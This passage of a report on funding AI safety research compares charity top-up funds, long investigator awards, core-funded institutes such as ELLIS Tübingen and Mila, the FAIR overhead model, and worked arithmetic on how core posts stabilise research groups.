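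The charity therefore chooses the research, the government decides how much to add, and the university decides how to spend the extra money. At 18 pence per pound, the latest figure from the Institute of Cancer Research, a £1 million grant to a university outside London would bring in an extra £180,000. But the grant would raise the four-year average by only £250,000, so the university would receive £45,000 a year for four years, and much of that could arrive after the project had ended.

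The rate has also fallen. The Institute of Cancer Research, which relies heavily on charities and wants a larger fund, calculates that universities received 33 pence per pound in 2008–09. Charities' spending on research more than doubled between the fund's introduction and 2023, while the government increased the fund only twice, both times modestly. The institute's complaint that three institutions take 44 per cent of the money is less persuasive, since a formula based on charity income will always give most to the universities that win most of it.

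A university can lose money even when the fund grows. The institute's allocation fell from £8.75 million in Research England's *2025 to 2026 grant data tables* to £8.34 million in its *2026 to 2027 grant data tables*, although the national fund rose by £4 million. Similarly, a new AI safety grant would move some of the fund from other universities to the one that won the grant, without bringing any more public money into research.

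Grants from American foundations may qualify for the top-up. *Income from charities*, older guidance from the higher education statistics agency (HESA), implies that an overseas charity can count if it would meet the English definition of a charity. It excludes charities that mainly distribute public money. Current guidance from the Office for Students (2026) lists open competition, external peer review and charitable purposes among the conditions. A grant awarded through an open call with outside reviewers is therefore more likely to qualify than one that a foundation arranges privately with one professor.

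A government or large donor could set up a similar fund for AI safety. If the fund had £5 million a year to add to £25 million of grants, it could pay 20 pence for each pound of grant money. If the grants doubled and the fund stayed the same, the rate would fall to 10 pence. The funder could promise a fixed rate instead, but then its costs would depend on how much other donors gave. The funder would also have to say whether any of the money must reach the safety group, because QR goes to the university.

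For 2025–26, UKRI (2025) planned to keep the UK's core funding at 64 pence for every pound of project funding. Times Higher Education's *UKRI budget quells fears over dual support research system* explains that this ratio compares universities' formula funding with competitive funding from the research councils. At that ratio, £27 million of safety grants, the size of the Alignment Project's first round, would come with about £17 million of core funding.

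The English fund may change. The science minister, Vallance (2025), told Parliament in *Charity Research Support Fund* that Research England was assessing the fund's effectiveness as part of a wider review.

### Long awards to investigators

A funder can also choose a researcher instead of a project, pay for the researcher's small group for five to seven years and then decide whether to continue. The researcher chooses the questions and can change them without asking the funder. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute works this way. A study found that its scientists produced a larger number of highly cited papers, but could not separate the effect of freedom from that of generous funding.

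Similar posts exist in AI. ELLIS's *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows* (2025) advertised six-year posts at a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, with money for staff, equipment and running costs. The investigators do no teaching, and one route can lead to a permanent job at a neighbouring Max Planck institute. ELLIS's *Two Full Professorships (W3) of Machine Learning and Intelligent Systems* (2026) offers tenured chairs at the University of Tübingen with permanent core funding that can pay for doctoral students. Canada is expanding its AI chairs programme, according to Mila's *Canada's National AI Strategy*, and the University of Toronto has a new chair that U of T Magazine's *A New Chair for the Next Stage of AI* describes as a place for "bold, exploratory work". All of these posts are for AI in general, so a safety researcher can apply, but the host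 can equally appoint someone who works on robotics.

ryancarey, in *ryancarey's Shortform*, makes a case for longer awards that depends on cost. Some people in the effective altruism community have applied for grants every year and never been refused. Promising them a stable income may be cheaper than offering them better pay, because the funder would have kept paying them anyway.

The extra cost of guaranteeing several years of funding depends on the chance of renewal. Suppose a funder pays a researcher one year at a time and has a 95 per cent chance of renewing the grant each year. Over five years it can expect to pay for about 4.5 years, so guaranteeing all five would cost roughly a tenth more. If the chance of renewal is only 50 per cent, it can expect to pay for 1.9 years, and the guarantee would cost more than two and a half times as much. A long award therefore adds little to the expected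 cost of funding someone with a strong record, but much more to that of funding a newcomer. A young field needs newcomers, so a funder that gave long awards only when the extra cost was small would do little to enlarge it.

The design can also fail after a good appointment. The researcher may leave for a company, which leaves the group without its purpose, or the university may decline to pay once the award ends. The funder can reduce the second risk by getting a written commitment from the university in advance, but many universities now avoid such promises.

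### An institute with a base budget

The ELLIS Institute Tübingen has core funding, and its safety researchers also win project grants. In 2022 the Hector Foundation, the charity of a co-founder of the software company SAP, agreed to give the institute €100 million over ten years. The state of Baden-Württemberg added €25 million and promised to provide a building and administration, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*.

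Tübingen AI Center's *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH as Hector-Endowed Fellows* reports that the institute planned to recruit up to 15 principal investigators. The centre calls the foundation's gift an endowment, but ELLIS (2022) describes funding over ten years. An endowment of €100 million might pay out €4 million a year indefinitely. Spending the whole sum over ten years would provide €10 million a year, or about €670,000 for each of 15 investigators, but the money would then run out.

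Three of the investigators lead groups that work on AI safety. In February 2026 they won a two-year award through the Alignment Project. The award pays for five researchers to study whether AI models can detect when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*, 2026). One of the three, Maksym Andriushchenko, also has $1 million from Coefficient Giving for his safety research (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving*).

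The institute chooses the investigators, who choose their questions, and outside funders decide which projects to enlarge. A six-year post outlasts a two-year grant, so the leader will still be there when the grant ends, though the five researchers will need new money. The post also helps to win the grant, since the Alignment Project requires a lead applicant to have a contract that covers the whole award. Andriushchenko and Sahar Abdelnabi had joined the institute only in the autumn of 2025. However, they might have won grants at any host institution, so it is not clear that the base budget caused their success.

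The state's promise to provide administration may matter as much as the funding. The Future of Humanity Institute had plenty of money but depended on a faculty that could not or would not process its appointments. Tübingen's institute is a separate organisation with links to the university and the Max Planck Society, so it can hire people itself and still work with doctoral students.

This arrangement's main weakness is that the foundation's funding agreement ends after ten years. If the agreement began in 2022, an investigator who started a six-year post in 2028 would still have two years left when the money ran out. Winning more grants could also strain the base budget if those grants paid little overhead, because the same administrators and machines would have to support more people. And since the institute covers all of machine learning, it could replace a departing safety researcher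 with someone who works in another area.

Mila, an AI institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded, is a less clear example. It has large public grants for its general work and some connection with AI safety. Quebec announced C$36 million for it in February 2026. According to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*, the money comes from the province's five-year innovation strategy. IJF's *Mila*, an entry in a database of Canadian public records, lists C$21.2 million from government and related bodies, mainly the Quebec government, the federal industry department and the research organisation CIFAR.

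According to Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025*, the institute led the launch of Bengio's safety non-profit, LawZero, in Canada and contributed to the first International AI Safety Report. But LawZero is a separate organisation, and Mila (2026) describes the new Quebec money as support for university research, training and the use of AI in business, without giving a figure for safety.

An institute with a base budget, such as Mila, still has to raise money. The Logic reported that in July 2025 Mila joined two other Canadian institutes and CIFAR in asking the federal government for C$434 million (Hemmadi, 2026). Researchers at such an institute may write fewer applications, but its director has to win a few very large awards, and failing to win one would affect everyone there.

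UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) already gives core funding to 58 centres, institutes and similar bodies, and intends to align them with its new priorities. A safety institute could in principle join them, but its budget would then depend on those priorities.

### Paying for shared costs item by item

American university associations have proposed the Financial Accountability in Research (FAIR) model, a different way to pay overhead. *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the model would end negotiated rates and split overhead into two groups. The first covers shared costs that a university can calculate for a particular project, such as laboratory space, information services and regulatory checks. Most of these would appear in the budget as dollar amounts. The second covers general operations, such as personnel and purchasing, and could make up at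 most 15 per cent of the total award.

Consider again the American postdoctoral researcher whose first year costs $140,000, including a $40,000 server. Suppose the university calculates that the project will use $20,000 of office space, machine room and support staff. Direct and itemised costs then come to $160,000. Because the limit for general operations is a share of the whole award, the formula is:

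general operations = (15 ÷ 85) × (direct costs + itemised costs)

In this example, which uses invented costs, FAIR allows up to $28,235, for a total award of $188,235. The university receives $48,235 towards shared costs, compared with $57,000 at a 57 per cent negotiated rate and $14,000 from a foundation that pays 10 per cent. A laboratory with different needs, such as special ventilation, might receive more under FAIR than it does now.

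The method would remove an oddity in the present rules, under which the federal government pays no overhead on a server but probably does on cloud computing. Under FAIR, a group that bought servers, unlike one that used the cloud, could charge for the room and cooling the servers needed. The cloud bill would still raise the limit on general operations because it would make the total award larger.

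AAU's *Financial Accountability In Research (FAIR) Model* (2026) acknowledges that its design borrows from how private foundations pay for research. An AI safety foundation could use the same method without waiting for Congress. It would accept itemised charges for space and computing support and keep its 10 per cent limit for everything else.

Itemising shared costs also has drawbacks. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2025) notes that universities find it hard to work out how much of a shared resource one project uses. It also says some applicants reduce the cost of facilities or staff time in their budgets because they think a cheaper bid looks more competitive. If reviewers could see each shared cost on its own line, applicants might be more tempted to cut it. The payments would also stop with the grant, leaving the university to pay for an empty office or idle machine between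 projects.

The American government has not adopted FAIR. FAIR's supporters asked Congress to include it in the 2027 spending bill for the White House budget office and to keep the present system during a transition of at least two years. The law that protects rates on defence grants is a particular obstacle because, under the text that APLU reproduces, any alternative must lower the rate at every institution. Universities designed FAIR to show what research costs, which for some projects could be more than they receive now.

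### Funding less research at fuller cost

UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) describes the funder's efforts to make British grant budgets more realistic. In July 2026 UKRI published a statement on how universities should cost their bids. It had already told assessors to ignore any extra contribution that a host university offers. Since April 2025 it has also paid 80 per cent of equipment costs, with some exceptions, which leaves the university to pay £40,000 towards a £200,000 server.

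New grant terms in April 2026 let UKRI pay the extra cost of supporting a disabled researcher when the existing grant cannot cover it. Under the same terms, a project can now run more than six months late only for reasons to do with people, such as illness, so a safety group that lost eight months waiting for a computing cluster could recover at most six of them.

UKRI also adjusts grants for expected inflation, now at 2.48 per cent a year, up from 0.81 per cent. If a researcher costs £100,000 in the first year and her pay rises by 4 per cent a year, the adjustment still falls about £4,700 short over three years. Since June 2026 UKRI has published a timeline of future funding calls, which may help a group whose grant is about to end, but none of these measures gives the group its own budget.

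A funder that pays more of each project's cost can fund fewer projects unless its budget rises. The British postdoctoral post in the earlier examples has a full economic cost of £110,000 a year. The table shows what a funder with £8.8 million could fund.

| Share of full cost the funder pays | Cost to the funder per post | Number of posts | Amount universities must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | £66,000 | 133 | £5.9 million |
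| 80% | £88,000 | 100 | £2.2 million |
| 100% | £110,000 | 80 | Nothing |

A recent government white paper accepts that better cost recovery may mean "a lower volume of research but at a more sustainable level". Hillman, in *New test tubes or shiny buildings?*, worries that nobody has properly discussed the consequences for research outside the strongest universities and for people starting their careers. He adds that the government wants to improve cost recovery while restricting the overseas students whose fees currently fill the gap.

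The choice is harder because the cost figures are rough. One academic told Hillman that staff who do more research than their contracts allow will not admit it, which would make research look cheaper than it is. In that case, even the funder in the bottom row leaves universities to pay part of the cost. Another academic said that universities have a reason to exaggerate the cost, in which case that funder gives up more posts than it needs to. Hillman has found only one university that refused major new research projects because of its own figures, and it did so only temporarily.

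### What a few core posts do for a group

Core funding can make the size of a group more predictable without making the group larger on average. Suppose one AI safety group has ten grant-funded posts, and each grant has an even chance of renewal. Another has three core-funded posts and four grant-funded posts, with the same chance of renewal for each grant. If every post costs the same, both groups can expect to pay for five people on average after the renewal decisions.

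The standard deviation measures how far the result typically strays from that average. For *n* grant posts with an even chance of renewal, it is:

standard deviation = √(n × ½ × ½)

| After the renewal decisions | Ten grant posts | Three core posts and four grant posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 1 |
| Chance of two or fewer | 5.5% | 0 |
| Chance of eight or more | 5.5% | 0 |
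| Possible range | 0 to 10 | 3 to 7 |

The second group always keeps at least three people, who can maintain its software and train new members. It also writes four renewal applications instead of ten, but it cannot grow beyond seven people. A donor who thinks one unusually large and successful group would achieve more than several steady ones might prefer the first arrangement.

The two groups cost the same, on average, only after the grant decisions. Before then, the first group employs ten people and the second, which has core posts, employs seven. If neither group wins new grants and each remaining grant again has an even chance of continuing, the average falls to 2.5 people in the first group and four in the second, making the second more expensive.

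Like the earlier calculations on shared engineers, this example assumes that renewals are independent, but the field has few funders. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, says in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* that philanthropists fund most AI safety work. Public funders can also change many grants at once. UKRI temporarily suspended several major schemes in 2026 while it reorganised its spending, according to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model*.

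Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and each grant has a 75 per cent chance of renewal in a good year and 25 per cent in a bad one. Both groups still average five people. But the group with ten grant posts now has a 26 per cent chance of falling to two people or fewer, up from 5.5 per cent. The standard deviation of its size rises to 2.9, while the other group's rises only to 1.3. Core posts are therefore worth more when grants tend to succeed or fail together, provided the core money comes from a different donor. If the same donor pays for both, the group with core posts could lose all seven of its posts at once.

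Hiring mistakes also do more harm in core posts. If each core appointment has a one-in-five chance of turning out badly, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of the three will. The end of a grant gives the group a natural point to part with someone, but it also loses good people this way. Reviewing each core post after five or six years would limit the harm from a mistake, but the group could no longer be sure of keeping three people.
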